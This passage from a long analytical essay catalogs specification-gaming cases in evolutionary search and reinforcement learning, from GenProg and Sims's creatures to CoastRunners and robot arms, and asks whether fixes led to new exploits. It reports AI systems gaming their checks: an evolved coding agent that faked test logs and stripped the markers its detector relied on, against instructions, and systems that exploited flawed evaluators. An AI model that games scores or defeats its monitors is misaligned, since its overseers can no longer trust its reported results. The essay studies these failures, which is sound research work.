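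These poor learners scored badly, so they are not a second exploit. But they do make "easily solved" a little too strong as a description of the whole project. The fix removed the alternating networks, but the good learners also depended on other design choices.

### Carbon atoms in one place

In the carbon search, the flaw was in a well-vetted model of the forces between carbon atoms. William Punch, a computer scientist also at Michigan State, worked with physicists to find new low-energy structures similar to the buckyball, a hollow ball of 60 carbon atoms. The evolutionary algorithm used the physicists' model as its fitness function, and arrangements with lower energy scored better.

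The algorithm found very low-energy arrangements by putting all the atoms at the same point. The physicists asked, "Why did your genetic algorithm violate the laws of physics?" Punch's team asked in return why the physics model had not detected that case.

Lehman and colleagues don't give the model's equations, but an invented model shows how this can happen. It subtracts one unit of energy for every pair of atoms within bonding distance and has no penalty for atoms that come too close. In a buckyball, each of the 60 atoms has three neighbours, which makes 90 bonds and an energy of −90. If all 60 atoms are at a single point, they form 60 × 59 / 2 = 1,770 pairs within bonding distance, and the energy is −1,770. The model may be accurate for every arrangement a physicist would think to give it, but a search that only minimises energy will still move away from those arrangements at once.

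The physicists changed their model so that atoms could no longer coincide, and the team ran the search again. It again returned structures with excellent energies, but these broke a different physical law, and the physicists then left the project.

The account does not name the second law. In the invented model, one guess is that even with a minimum distance between atoms, dense clumps would have the lowest energies. An atom in such a clump could have up to about twelve neighbours, although carbon forms at most four bonds. A third patch, limiting the number of bonds, might leave some further gap. Nobody found out whether the real model had many gaps left or just one.

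The carbon search is therefore a clear report of one fix followed by another exploit, but it gives no evidence about what a second fix would have done. It is also thinly documented. Lehman and colleagues cite a publication for most of their stories but not for this one, and Punch, one of their co-authors, appears to be the only witness to have described it in print. The physicists might remember their reasons for leaving differently.

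Such accounts often stop even earlier, as in a similar case from geophysics. Marc Schoenauer and his collaborators tried to infer the layers of rock underground from the echoes of controlled explosions. Their fitness function was a standard criterion in the field, and evolution produced layouts that scored very highly on it. But an expert saw chaotic piles of polyhedral rocks that nobody with experience of seismic data would accept. The collection doesn't say what the team changed, or whether the next layouts were any better.

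### GenProg and its tests

GenProg repairs faulty programs by evolution. Its fitness function counts the tests that an altered copy of the program passes. According to squaresLab's *Evolutionary Program Repair*, the search stops when a copy fixes the bug and keeps all the required functions. In practice, a function is "required" if one of the tests checks for it.

In his slides *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*, Weimer (2013), one of GenProg's creators, compares automated repair to a whiny child who points out that you told him to get into the bathtub but never told him to wash.

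| What the tests or rules required | What GenProg produced | Change and result that Weimer reports |
|---|---|---|
| The web server nullhttpd should pass five tests, without a security hole in its handling of POST requests, which send data to the server | A server that can't handle POST requests | With a sixth test, a high-quality repair |
| A sorting program's output should be in order | A program that always outputs an empty list | With more tests, a better repair |
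| The output should match a file of trusted answers | A program that deletes the trusted file and outputs nothing | None |
| A program should not use too much processor time | A program that sleeps forever | None |
| Programs should pass the tests for the language PHP | A program that always crashes, which the test software misreads as a pass | None |

Lehman and colleagues describe the sorting program, the deleted file and the sleeping program one after another, but the three cases come from separate experiments and are not a series in which GenProg got round each new rule. The rule that outputs must match a file did not replace the rule that outputs must be in order, and no one introduced the limit on processor time in response to the deleted file.

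The sleeping program comes closest to a successive exploit. GenProg's developers limited processor time because altered programs can easily fall into an infinite loop. A program that sleeps also never finishes, but it uses almost no processor time. If loops had been earning good scores, then the limit was a fix and sleeping was the next exploit. But a looping program normally only wastes the researcher's time, so the limit looks more like a precaution than a response to an exploit, though neither account settles which it was.

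One program erased the target files when it ran, and the scoring function gave full marks when it found no file to compare against. From then on, every other program in the population also got full marks, including plainly broken ones, so selection could no longer favor better programs. The developers noticed because so many programs suddenly had perfect scores.

The exploit in the PHP case came from an error in reading test results. When a program ends, it returns a number that encodes whether it succeeded, failed or crashed, and other software has to decode that number. GenProg's wrapper and PHP's own test software decoded it differently, so some crashes registered as passes. Weimer asks who would be responsible for such an error at a company.

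Some of GenProg's odd results were accidents rather than exploits, as one should expect when running thousands of randomly altered programs. Some programs shut down the process that had started them. Others used so much memory that the operating system killed GenProg itself, or sent the developers so much email that Amazon, which was renting them the computers, warned them that they looked like spammers. Weimer doesn't suggest that any of this raised a score.

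Lehman and colleagues conclude their account of GenProg by writing that "in all cases" changing the fitness function or forbidding certain behaviours eventually led to debugged and improved programs. If that were literally true, GenProg would add several successes to a count of how often fixes work. Weimer's slides support the claim for nullhttpd and the sorting program, but for the deleted file, the sleeping program and the crash, they describe only the exploit. Weimer is a co-author of the 2018 collection and may well know how those three cases ended. However, "eventually" leaves open how many fixes each case took, and the count depends on that number.

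Reports of repaired programs also call for some caution. In the best-known test of GenProg, Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues reported in *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* that it had fixed 55 of 105 bugs, at a cost of about 8 dollars each. Other researchers later found that for 37 of the 55 bugs, none of the reported patches gave correct outputs even on the inputs in the test suite used to accept them. The patches had been accepted because the software that ran those tests contained errors.

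That finding concerns a particular set of bugs and doesn't show that the repairs of nullhttpd or the sorting program were bad. It does show that many programs could pass faulty test software while their developers, who had seen the PHP crash and knew the danger, believed the programs were fixed. A project may be labelled "intended behaviour" because the fix worked or because nobody has noticed the next exploit yet.

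Weimer draws two practical conclusions. He proposes asking of any test whether an empty program, an infinite loop or a program that always crashes could pass it. A developer can ask this before running the search at all, and each question rules out a whole family of exploits. He also suggests a rule of thumb:

repair quality = min(technique, test suite)

The quality of a repair is limited by whichever is worse, the search method or the tests. Better tests ruled out the empty list, but they could lead to a working sorting program only because GenProg could find one. If GenProg could not reach any correct change to the program, perfect tests would leave it with no repair, which is still better than a false one.

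### Language models that write the mutations

GenProg changes programs more or less at random. In several recent systems, a language model instead reads a program and writes the next version, while selection works as before. The model can rewrite a whole function in one step, so the search can reach exploits that would otherwise need a long series of lucky random changes. It can also reach proper solutions more easily, and there is no general reason to expect one effect to outweigh the other.

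The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues presented in 2025, evolves programs that write code. Each program, or agent, uses a language model to propose changes to its own source code, and the system scores the changed agents on programming problems. The researchers noticed that the language model sometimes produced a false log of the code passing tests that the model had never run. The log then became part of the model's input, and the model proceeded as though the code worked.

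The researchers set up a search for agents without this fault. They scored agents using markers in the record of each genuine tool use, which let a program tell real logs from invented ones. Many of the evolved agents improved. But in some cases the search produced an agent that removed the markers, against explicit instructions. The detector relied on those markers to identify invented logs, so it wrongly counted the agent as a success.

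The false logs are better described as an ordinary fault than as a first exploit, because they misled the agent about its own code, which would tend to lower its score on the programming problems. Removing the markers did exploit a score, one that the researchers had created to deal with that fault. The episode therefore supports a slightly different point from the Avida case: a measure introduced to correct a problem gives a search one more thing to exploit.

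In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which evolves programs for graphics processors, and claimed that it often made them 10 to 100 times faster. Outside programmers soon found that one of the most impressive results was slower than the original. Sakana AI then acknowledged that some programs had avoided the check for correct answers by exploiting a flaw in how the evaluation code handled memory, and that there were other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. The company said that it had tightened the evaluation and was revising its paper. The exploits came to light together, after publication, so there is no sign that fixing one led to another.

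Mathematicians have had similar trouble with AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system of this type. Terence Tao and three colleagues tried it on dozens of problems, and in 2025 Tao described one of them, a search for polygons in which every corner is equidistant from four others. Their checking program treated distances as equal if they agreed to a high numerical precision. AlphaEvolve placed many of the corners in almost the same spot, which made the differences between the distances too small for the checker to detect.

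Tao's remedy for such problems is to have the checker use exact arithmetic or assume the worst-case rounding error. Like repairing a faulty collision check, this removes every exploit of its kind at once. It could not guarantee that the search would find a valid polygon, though, because nobody knew at the time whether a convex polygon of this kind existed.

### Eurisko and the changing rules of a war game

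An older case is Eurisko, a program written by Douglas Lenat of Stanford University that used rules of thumb to propose new designs and could revise those rules. In June 1981 Lenat applied it to Trillion Credit Squadron, a science-fiction war game in which players design fleets of warships within an imaginary budget of a trillion credits. The story is often told as a contest between the program and the people trying to stop it.

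According to a contemporary abstract quoted in the forum thread *Rules and Game Conventions*, the designs had to satisfy several hundred rules and constraints. In *One Genius’ Lonely Crusade to Teach a Computer Common Sense*, Metz describes several hundred players meeting in a banquet hall in San Mateo, California, over the Fourth of July weekend. Eurisko's fleet won the tournament, which had six single-elimination rounds.

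In the version Lenat later told journalists, the organisers changed the rules for 1982, and a fleet's agility now mattered. Eurisko's new fleet destroyed its own damaged ships so that they would not slow the rest, and it won again. The organisers told Lenat they would end the tournament if he won a third time, and he stopped entering.

A draft from the time, Housman's (1982) *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications*, supports part of this. Housman ran some of the tournaments, and his draft survives in an archive of Stanford's old computer files, in a directory with Lenat's initials. He writes that the "Rocks" won the 1981 tournaments, rather than the sleek "Star Destroyers", and that the nuclear missile was the best weapon. He then goes through the rules he thinks need fixing.

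Several of these are plain loopholes. Missiles were free and weightless, and a one-ton turret with three launchers could reload forever. Housman proposed that each turret hold 30 missiles, ten per launcher, and that storing more use up tonnage. Some ships were statistically impossible to hit. Designers were also fitting single batteries of many different weapons to absorb damage rather than to fire them, because the rules let a lone battery take damage in stages. Some games had run for 550 rounds without a result.

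The draft also includes a proposal to let players abandon ships damaged in combat. If this or a similar proposal became a rule, sinking one's own damaged ships in 1982 was close to using the rules as intended. Another participant anticipated a successive exploit when commenting in the draft on a proposed rule that would have let attackers slip behind the enemy's lines and fire at the ships there. The commenter worried that someone would hide a huge warship between two small fighters.

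Housman doesn't mention Eurisko, however, and says his aim is to improve the game's balance. The draft also doesn't establish which rules changed. He writes that he had tried the modifications in consolation rounds and would bring them into regular play as soon as they were officially adopted. Some 35 years later, a Traveller player called petedavies looked for the details and found a listing of the 1981 fleet but none for 1982. Accounts disagreed about whether special tournament rules applied, and his best guess was that they didn't in 1981 and probably did in 1982.

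Even if the familiar story is entirely accurate, it does not fit the definitions used here well. The aim of a tournament is to win within the rules, and Eurisko's fleets did so. Whether the winning design was an exploit depends on whose intentions count. Lenat got what he wanted, but the organisers wanted battles that people would enjoy. They changed the rules to save their game, not to make Eurisko behave in a particular way.

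A clearer exploit appeared in a 1997 five-in-a-row tournament, played on an unlimited board, that Risto Miikkulainen organised for his students at the University of Texas. One student's evolved neural network won many matches by making a move extremely far away. The opposing programs expanded their representation of the board to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed. These wins were within the rules but did not come from good play. Lehman and colleagues report no later change to the rules, so this is an exploit without a fix.

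It is also hard to say how much of Eurisko's success came from search. Lenat reviewed the results as the program ran, discarded ideas he thought were bad, and credited himself with about 60 per cent of the 1981 victory. A person who understands the new rules can find a gap in them without trying thousands of designs. The 1982 victory may therefore show a skilled designer and a helpful program adapting together to a rule change, with no way to separate their contributions.

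## Case reports: simulated creatures and physics bugs

Lenat checked Eurisko's designs by hand, but simulated creatures usually evolve for hours with nobody watching. Their score is often a simple distance or height, which makes it easier to work out which part of the score or the simulator an exploit relied on.

Karl Sims published the best-known work of this kind in 1994. His creatures had bodies of jointed blocks, and small neural networks drove the joints. Both the bodies and the networks evolved. He typically kept a population of 300, let the best fifth survive each generation, and ran each evolution for 50 to 100 generations. On 32 processors of a Connection Machine, a parallel supercomputer, 100 generations took about three hours.

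### Falling over instead of walking

Sims scored his walkers on their average speed over ten simulated seconds. According to Lehman and colleagues, he hoped for clever limbs or a snake-like crawl but got tall creatures that fell over, some of which also somersaulted to travel further.

If a rigid 10-metre tower fell flat without its foot slipping, its centre of mass would start 5 metres above the ground and end 5 metres to one side. Over ten seconds, that is an average horizontal speed of half a metre per second. A taller tower would score more, so selection favours height.

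Sims changed the test procedure but kept the same scoring. Before scoring began, he ran the simulation without friction or muscle forces until the creature's centre of mass had sunk to a stable minimum height. An unsteady tower now fell before the ten-second scoring period and gained nothing from the fall. The fix applied to any kind of fall, so Sims didn't have to specify which ones to rule out.

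Even with the settling period, a tower with a broad foot might stay upright until the period ended and then use a muscle to knock itself over. Sims reported no such case. His published walkers shuffled, hobbled, hopped, crawled like inchworms or moved with a lizard-like gait. Some rocked themselves forward by wagging an appendage in the air, and he accepted these too, because he used "walking" loosely for any movement over land. A fix is more likely to lead to the intended behaviour when so many behaviours qualify, and Sims might have needed several more fixes if he had wanted a steady gait on two legs.

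In another of Sims's projects that year, two creatures competed for control of a cube, and some very tall ones won by falling onto it before their opponents could reach it. Sims then made taller creatures start further back. This is a separate case, with its own score and fix, but it also relied on the potential energy of a tall body.

### How a simulator gives away energy

Sims's swimmers and jumpers got their energy from errors in the simulated physics. A simulator moves time forward in steps, and the simplest way to do so, Euler integration, treats speed and force as constant during each step. Take a body part of mass 1 that a joint pulls back towards its resting position like a spring. Let x be its distance from that position, v its velocity, ω the rate at which it swings back and forth (in radians per second) and h the length of a time step. One Euler step gives

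x′ = x + hv

v′ = v − hω²x

v′² + ω²x′² = (1 + h²ω²)(v² + ω²x²)

The quantity v² + ω²x² is twice the part's energy. It would stay constant in reality, but each step of the simulation multiplies it by 1 + h²ω². If h is 0.1, the energy grows by 1% per step when ω is 1 and doubles every step when ω is 10.

According to Lehman and colleagues, Euler integration had worked well for typical motion in Sims's first simulator. Its error is small for slow movements but very large for fast ones, which explains why his swimmers gained so much by twitching.

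The simulator Sims described in 1994 used a more accurate method, Runge-Kutta-Fehlberg integration, which estimates its own error and adjusts the step size accordingly. In the example with ω equal to 1, a method of this kind changes the energy by roughly one part in a hundred million per step, instead of one part in a hundred. Twitching no longer gave creatures a useful amount of free energy. The swimmers Sims published paddled, wagged their tails, sculled with flippers or wound through the water like snakes.

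Collisions can supply free energy too. A simulator often notices that two objects have collided only when they already overlap, and it then pushes them apart. Suppose it does this with an imaginary spring of stiffness k. A spring pressed in to depth d stores an energy of ½kd². If the objects approach each other at speed v, they can go from not touching to a depth of almost vh in a single time step, without doing any of the work of pressing the spring in. They then receive up to

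½k(vh)²

of energy for nothing. Halving the time step cuts this to a quarter.

Sims's jumpers, which knocked two of their own corners together, exploited an error in the collision code. Other creatures grew paddle-like appendages and moved by hitting their own bodies with them. In a correct simulation a creature can't push itself along this way, because the blow pushes the paddle and the body equally hard in opposite directions. Sims's simulator did not conserve momentum properly, so the two pushes did not cancel. The published version guarded against some collision errors by shortening the time step whenever two parts overlapped by more than a set tolerance.

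Lehman and colleagues report that after Sims patched these exploits, the creatures "eventually" evolved many ways of moving that did not violate the laws of physics. As with GenProg, "eventually" leaves the number of patches unclear. Sims was a co-author of the collection, and his 1994 results support the claim, although he found fewer strategies for jumping than for swimming or walking. In 1994 he wrote about physics bugs only in general terms, warning that evolving creatures would inevitably exploit any energy leak, even one from rounding errors, and calling this a lazy and often amusing way to debug a simulator.

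### Two ways to measure a jump

Peter Krčah's jumpers went from static towers to flipping poles after he changed the score. His first score, based on the centre of gravity, seems to have worked fairly well. Lehman and colleagues report that it produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, and only occasionally a tower. Yet a motionless tower 30 cm tall would have outscored those jumpers, because its centre of gravity would be 15 cm up, while theirs, if it was halfway up the body, reached about 14.5 cm.

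Under his second score, which was based on the block that had started lowest, the flipping poles scored nearly ten times as high as the earlier jumps. A pole about 70 cm long could lift its foot ten times as high as a 7 cm jump.

The new exploit used the same kind of tall body as the old one, with a kick added to start the fall. Yudkowsky's argument predicts this resemblance. The fix had stopped creatures from scoring by standing still, but extra height was still useful.

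Sims had described a very similar measure in 1994, the maximum height of the creature's lowest part. If the program identifies the lowest part at every moment, a flipped pole scores almost nothing, because its lowest part is now its head, which is close to the ground. Krčah's program chose the block once, at the start, and kept measuring it. A tall creature could still exploit Sims's version by curling up as it falls, which would lift its lowest part towards its centre of mass without a jump. But that requires a quick, well-timed movement, and the search might never produce it.

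No published account describes a third score for these experiments. Krčah (2008), in *Towards Efficient Evolutionary Design of Autonomous Robots*, used jumping as one of four tasks to compare a new evolutionary algorithm with a standard one. He ran each configuration 30 times and counted how many creatures the algorithm had to test before one reached a set winning score. In the slides for that work, he doesn't specify how he measured jumping. Regardless of the measure, the comparison could not show whether the creatures jumped, because a flipping pole that reached the winning score would also have counted as a success.

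Another option is to keep the original score and add penalties. In *Emergent Morphology*, Ventrella evolved animated figures for locomotion and added three terms to make them move more realistically. Figures gained points for holding their heads high and lost points for moving them or hitting the ground with them. Locomotion improved in every population, but in some, the figures swung their heads wildly to shift their centre of mass or used their heads as feet.

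Penalties of this kind only work if they are large enough. If an extra metre of travel adds 10 points and each bump of the head subtracts 1, a figure that gains a metre by using its head as a foot five times is still 5 points ahead. Ventrella kept the reward for locomotion constant and varied the weights of the other terms, and remarked that choosing the proportions was "not trivial". He seems to have added the terms as a general encouragement rather than to stop an exploit he had already seen, so they are not clearly a fix.

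### Taylor and Massey's swimmers

In 1999 and early 2000, Taylor and Massey, two employees of the physics software company MathEngine, rebuilt Sims's system on ordinary PCs. *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers* (Taylor and Massey, 2001) describes the exploits they encountered and the fixes they tried. Their account is more informative than most because they wrote it soon after the work and included fixes that only partly helped.

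The creatures' body parts were rounded cylinders, and the maximum number of parts was usually set between 4 and 10. The population size and number of generations were about the same as Sims's, and a run took four to eight hours. In the simplest scoring system, a creature earned points for how far its centre of mass moved during a test of 10 to 50 simulated seconds.

In water, this tended to select creatures that gave one push and then drifted to a halt. One push was enough to win because most of the random creatures in the first generations hardly moved. In many runs the population then got stuck, because no easy series of mutations led from one push to repeated pushing, which would have scored higher. The toppling creature in the discussion of theory was likewise an exploit that scored less than the intended behaviour.

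Taylor and Massey thought that longer tests might have helped in some cases. For example, if one hard push carries a creature 2 metres and a clumsy paddler covers 0.1 metres per second, the pusher wins a 10-second test by 2 metres to 1, but the paddler wins a 50-second test by 5 metres to 2. The longer test takes five times as much computing, though, and the paddler might still stop moving after it ends. Taylor and Massey faced this dilemma many times.

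Taylor and Massey also tried a remedy from Sims, who had given extra weight to a swimmer's speed in the last part of the test, apparently with success. It helped somewhat, but their populations still got stuck on one-push swimmers fairly often. This was the original exploit surviving an incomplete fix, not a second exploit.

The two projects may have differed less than it seems. Sims ran many separate evolutions, inspected the best creatures from each, and published a selection, so a fix that worked in only half of his runs would still have given him plenty of good swimmers. Taylor and Massey described how often their runs failed. Neither project published the share of runs that ended with one-push swimmers before and after the change, so we can't compare the two results directly.

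The fix could also have introduced a new exploit. To give more weight to the end of the test, Taylor and Massey had to measure the distance moved in each slice of time. If they counted movement in any direction, a creature could score just as well by swimming in circles as by swimming straight, whereas the original measure, total distance from the start, didn't reward circling. If they counted only one direction, they had to decide which. They found these decisions easy enough to make, and they don't report a population of circling swimmers.

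In some other runs, creatures started folded up and then unfolded in one direction. A creature that starts folded at the starting line and unfolds into a straight body one metre long moves its centre of mass about half a metre. Here too, when selection favoured the trick early on, populations sometimes failed to evolve beyond it.

Taylor and Massey also tried other measures of distance, such as the distance moved by whichever body part had moved least. This should deal with unfolding, because one end of the body stays at the starting line and the creature scores zero. It would not deal with one-push swimmers, since a push moves every part of the body. They don't report how well this measure worked. They also don't report whether unfolding first appeared before or after they changed the score to discourage single pushes, so it is unclear whether one fix led to the next exploit.

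A third problem came from the physics engine, which normally worked in steps of 0.05 seconds. Taylor and Massey tried to limit the forces on the joints, but some creatures still evolved movements too violent for the engine to simulate accurately at that step size. Errors built up until the engine gave the body parts wildly wrong velocities and the creature exploded. Parts flying off at high speed could carry a creature's centre of mass a long way, although the paper doesn't give scores for exploded creatures.

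The physics engine produced warnings when an explosion was close. Taylor and Massey counted the warnings for each creature and stopped its test if there were too many. They also checked for explosions directly, for example by looking for very high velocities. These checks removed the worst cases but didn't fix the cause, so a creature could still have gained a little false energy while staying under the threshold. A smaller time step would have addressed the cause but slowed every run. Taylor and Massey expected any evolutionary project to need such checks with any of the available engines.

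Thomas Ray used the same engine to evolve creatures by choosing the ones he liked to watch. He deliberately selected some whose bodies flew apart and then came back together, which other users were trying to prevent, because he cared more about how the creatures looked than about real physics.

Taylor and Massey concluded that whatever fitness function they used, there often seemed to be a way for creatures to score highly without doing what they had hoped for. They called the problem "not insurmountable", because a more careful fitness function could presumably detect and penalise every unwanted behaviour, but they did not build one to test this. They objected to that approach because they wanted to produce creatures from a short, general description of a task, and a long list of special rules would have defeated the purpose.

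Even the simple scores sometimes produced the intended behaviour. Many creatures swam like snakes, others pushed against the water with appendages or spiralled through it like corkscrews, and a few crawled. However, the researchers often looked at a run after a few generations and continued it only if something interesting or unusual seemed to be evolving. They would probably have abandoned a run full of one-push swimmers. Abandoning the runs in which an exploit appears avoids the exploit without fixing it, so we can't credit all of these successes to the changes in the score.

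### Soft robots that vibrated across the ground

More than a decade later, evolution could influence the time step itself. Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues (2013), in *Unshackling Evolution*, evolved soft robots, each made of up to 1,000 small cubes in the standard set-up. Some cubes swelled and shrank rhythmically like muscle, and others were passive, either soft or stiff. A robot's score was the distance its centre of mass moved in ten muscle cycles.

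To save computation, the simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cubes, which it treated as more stable. Lehman and colleagues describe how robots evolved to have only a few cubes and so got a long time step. Their lowest cubes could then sink into the ground between steps, before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator pushed the cubes back out, and the robots used the energy this added to vibrate and drift quickly across the ground. In the spring calculation above, doubling the time step can quadruple the energy added, so robots benefited considerably from being small.

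The researchers increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum size of a robot, and adjusted the calculation of the time step so that cubes would sink into the ground less. The shorter time step reduces the free energy at its source, and the damping absorbs some of what remains. The minimum size only stops robots from shrinking far enough to get the longest time steps. On its own, it might have produced a population of robots at exactly the minimum size, still vibrating but less effectively. Because the researchers made all three changes together, nobody knows whether one would have been enough.

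The published robots are a reason to count this as a success. Cheney and colleagues describe one that galloped like a dog, others that moved like inchworms, and others that pushed themselves with a large hind leg. They ran evolution 35 times for each version of the experiment, with 30 robots and 1,000 generations per run. They also archived the source code and every evolved robot, so an outsider could rerun the robots with a finer time step and see whether any slowed down. Few of the older projects left enough material for such a test.

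In one version of the experiment, a robot's score fell with its number of cubes, so a robot using 400 of the possible 1,000 was credited with only 60% of the distance it travelled. Like the old exploit, this favoured small bodies. Cheney and colleagues found three types of movement that appeared only when the score penalised cubes, connections between cubes or muscle. They named one the Jitter, because it travelled by bouncing its back section up and down. If the three patches did leave some free energy, small or bouncing robots would be the first place to look for it, though there may be nothing wrong with the Jitter, since bouncing is a reasonable way for a soft body to move.

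### Walls, aircraft brakes and real robots

In NERO, robots evolve while the game is running, and players put up walls so that the robots will learn to get around obstacles. The robots instead evolved to climb the walls, which defeated their purpose, by exploiting a little-known bug in the Torque game engine. A single fix to that bug seems to have been enough to stop the climbing.

The fix had the advantage of making climbing impossible instead of penalising it, and it left the robots few ways to get past a wall besides walking around it. Many more people saw the robots after NERO's release in 2005, and players would probably have noticed another exploit as obvious as wall-climbing. Still, Lehman and colleagues present wall-climbing as one of several humorous and unrealistic behaviours during the game's development. They don't describe the others, so the evidence of a successful fix covers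 only this bug, not the whole project.

In 1997 Robert Feldt used evolution to design control software for the brakes that stop aircraft when they land on a carrier. The aircraft hooks onto a cable, and the software varies the pressure on two drums attached to the cable. Feldt expected the task to take many generations, but evolution produced nearly perfect scores almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator.

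The simulator could store the force on the aircraft only up to a maximum value, and anything larger rolled over to zero. For instance, a program that stores whole numbers up to 65,535 may record 65,536 as 0. Some of the evolved software braked so hard that the recorded force was zero, and the simulator gave it a perfect score for being gentle on the aircraft and the pilot. Lehman and colleagues don't report whether Feldt fixed the calculation and ran the search again, but they do report that the case led to ideas about deliberately using evolution to find software bugs.

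An aircraft brake of this kind would fail its first real test, and so would a robot that depends on free energy. Hod Lipson and Jordan Pollack ran such a test in 2000 with crawling robots made of bars and motors. Their simulator treated the robot as balanced and at rest in every frame, which ruled out running and jumping but also prevented a robot from building up false speed from one step to the next. They then 3D-printed some of the evolved robots and fitted the motors. According to Taylor and Massey, the real robots moved much like the simulated ones, although the simplified physics caused differences in the measurements.

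## Case reports: reinforcement learning in games and simulated robots

Sims and Krčah wrote their own scores, so they could rewrite them when a creature exploited one by falling over. RL researchers who train agents on a commercial video game often use the points its makers designed for human players. This saves work and lets research groups compare results, but it also gives them a reason to keep a flawed score.

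### CoastRunners and Q*bert: exploits without a fix

In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe an agent that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players are supposed to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed these points would reflect the goal of finishing. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, arriving each time just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but scored on average 20% more than human players.

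Clark and Amodei report no fix. They propose research on learning from human demonstrations, having people rate the agent's runs, and training on many similar games to infer a common-sense reward. They don't describe trying any of these on CoastRunners.

Krakovna and colleagues (DeepMind, 2020) present the case as a mistake in reward shaping, in which an extra reward for hitting green blocks changed the best policy from finishing to circling. If so, potential-based shaping would have prevented the problem. But in OpenAI's account the score came from the targets, so the fix would have required adding a reward for finishing, which nobody has reported trying. That might have led to a second exploit, in which the boat circles for as long as the game allows and then finishes to collect the bonus as well.

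In the Atari game Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes to change their colour while chased by enemies. *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) tested a simple evolutionary algorithm on Q*bert and seven other Atari games. In each round, the algorithm made 798 random variations of a neural network, scored each by the points it earned in the game, and combined the best 50 into the next network.

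Two exploits turned up in Q*bert. In one, the player jumped off the pyramid when an enemy was next to it. The enemy followed and died, which earned enough points for an extra life, so the player could repeat this. In the other, the player finished the first level and then hopped about, apparently at random, until a bug made the cubes flash and the score rise rapidly.

The bug did not work every time. Over 30 evaluations, the best network averaged 263,242 points, with a standard deviation of 433,050. If the network earned a fixed large score whenever it triggered the bug and almost nothing otherwise, that score would have been about 976,000 points, and the network would have triggered the bug in about 27% of evaluations, or eight out of 30. The networks from the other two training runs averaged only 16,673 and 5,137 points.

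Neither of these two exploits in the same game is a successive exploit, because nobody changed the game or its scoring between them. Chrabaszcz and colleagues let each episode continue after the player lost a life, so that networks could learn strategies spanning several lives. They could easily have limited the first exploit to one use by ending each episode at the first death. They had little reason to do so, since they were comparing algorithms by score and presented the bug as evidence of what their own could find.

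### Stacking, pushing and grasping

Researchers who train simulated robots usually write the reward themselves. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov, Heess and colleagues trained the arm that flipped a Lego brick. Its task was to pick up one brick and stack it on another within 7.5 seconds. When the arm earned a reward only while the bricks were stacked, it learned nothing, because random movements almost never stack two bricks. Popov and colleagues therefore added rewards for reaching the brick and lifting it.

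They list three unexpected failures with these rewards. The arm sometimes gripped the brick in a way that made stacking impossible. It sometimes held the brick and never stacked it, because the reward for grasping stopped before the reward for stacking began. It also flipped the brick, because the program measured the brick's height from the wrong point.

The arm failed to stack even though stacking earned more. In the published reward, a lifted brick earns 0.25 per step and a stacked brick earns 1. If letting go means four steps without reward, the arm loses 1 point, which it makes up within two steps of a successful stack. But an arm that has never completed a stack has only lost reward by letting go. Like Taylor and Massey's one-push swimmers, it gets stuck on a behaviour that scores less than the intended one.

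The final reward rises from 0.25 to 0.5 as the arm brings the lifted brick towards the right place on the other brick. When every episode started with both bricks on the table, the arm learned the full task only with this increase in the reward.

It is less clear how Popov and colleagues dealt with the flipping. Their published reward requires the brick to be at least 3 cm above the table. A Duplo brick, the large kind of Lego they used, is about 2 cm tall, so turning one upside down on the table would not raise its underside far enough. They may have raised the threshold, corrected the reference point, or both.

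The trained arm stacked the bricks as intended in 95.5% of 1,000 trials from random starting positions. Popov and colleagues do not give the order of the failures or a separate result for each fix, so the three failures might have come one after another or all from the same early draft of the reward.

Popov and colleagues also avoided the intermediate rewards by starting training episodes at random points along successful runs by a controller they had already trained. The arm then often began close to a finished stack, so a reward for stacking alone was enough. This removes any exploit that depends on the intermediate rewards, but it requires a controller or a person who can already do the task.

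FetchPush is a simpler task, in which a simulated arm pushes a block to a target on a table. In the version documented by the Farama Foundation, which maintains software for RL research, the block has reached the target when it is within 5 cm of it. Another version of the reward is the negative of the distance between block and target. In 2018 a user named Chopra reported on GitHub that the arm had learned to move the table instead of the block. This presumably worked because the block moved with the table while the target stayed still.

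Fixing the table to the floor would make this exploit impossible. Chopra's report covers version 0 of the task and the Farama Foundation's documentation covers version 3, but the version numbers alone do not show whether anyone fixed the table in place. Without a report of what an arm learned afterwards, the outcome is unknown.

The simulated hand that only appeared to grasp an object came from OpenAI's work on training agents with human judgements instead of a written reward formula. Paul Christiano and colleagues describe the method in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017). People compare pairs of short clips, a neural network learns to predict their choices, and the agent uses those predictions as its reward. Christiano and colleagues estimate that 5,000 judgements take about five hours, or 3.6 seconds each, which leaves little time to work out from a single camera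 angle whether a hand is really touching an object.

OpenAI did not give a grasp success rate after adding the depth cues. Even with the cues, a judge might not notice that the hand is touching the object without gripping it, so it is unclear from the report whether the hand learned to grasp.

Competitions could also produce sequences of exploits and fixes, since entrants look for any advantage the rules allow. In the 2017 Learning to Run challenge, entrants had to make a simulated human body with 18 muscles run as fast as possible through an obstacle course. According to *Learning to Run challenge* (2018), they knew the types of obstacle but not where the obstacles would be in the final test. This rule favoured controllers that could cope with new courses, but it was a precaution in the original design rather than a fix.

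*Learning to Run challenge solutions* (Kidziński, Mohanty and colleagues, 2018) collects eight teams' methods. Many teams used reward shaping, but each modified its learning algorithm differently. To count the challenge as a case, we would need a record of what one team's runner did before and after a particular change.

### Gran Turismo: aggressive drivers and timid ones

Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022) describe their revisions in more detail in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*. They trained Gran Turismo Sophy, an agent that races against people in a realistic driving game, and rewarded it mainly for progress along the track. This was enough to produce record lap times when the agent drove alone, but against a fast opponent, it would learn to follow the other car and collect its reward without risking a collision.

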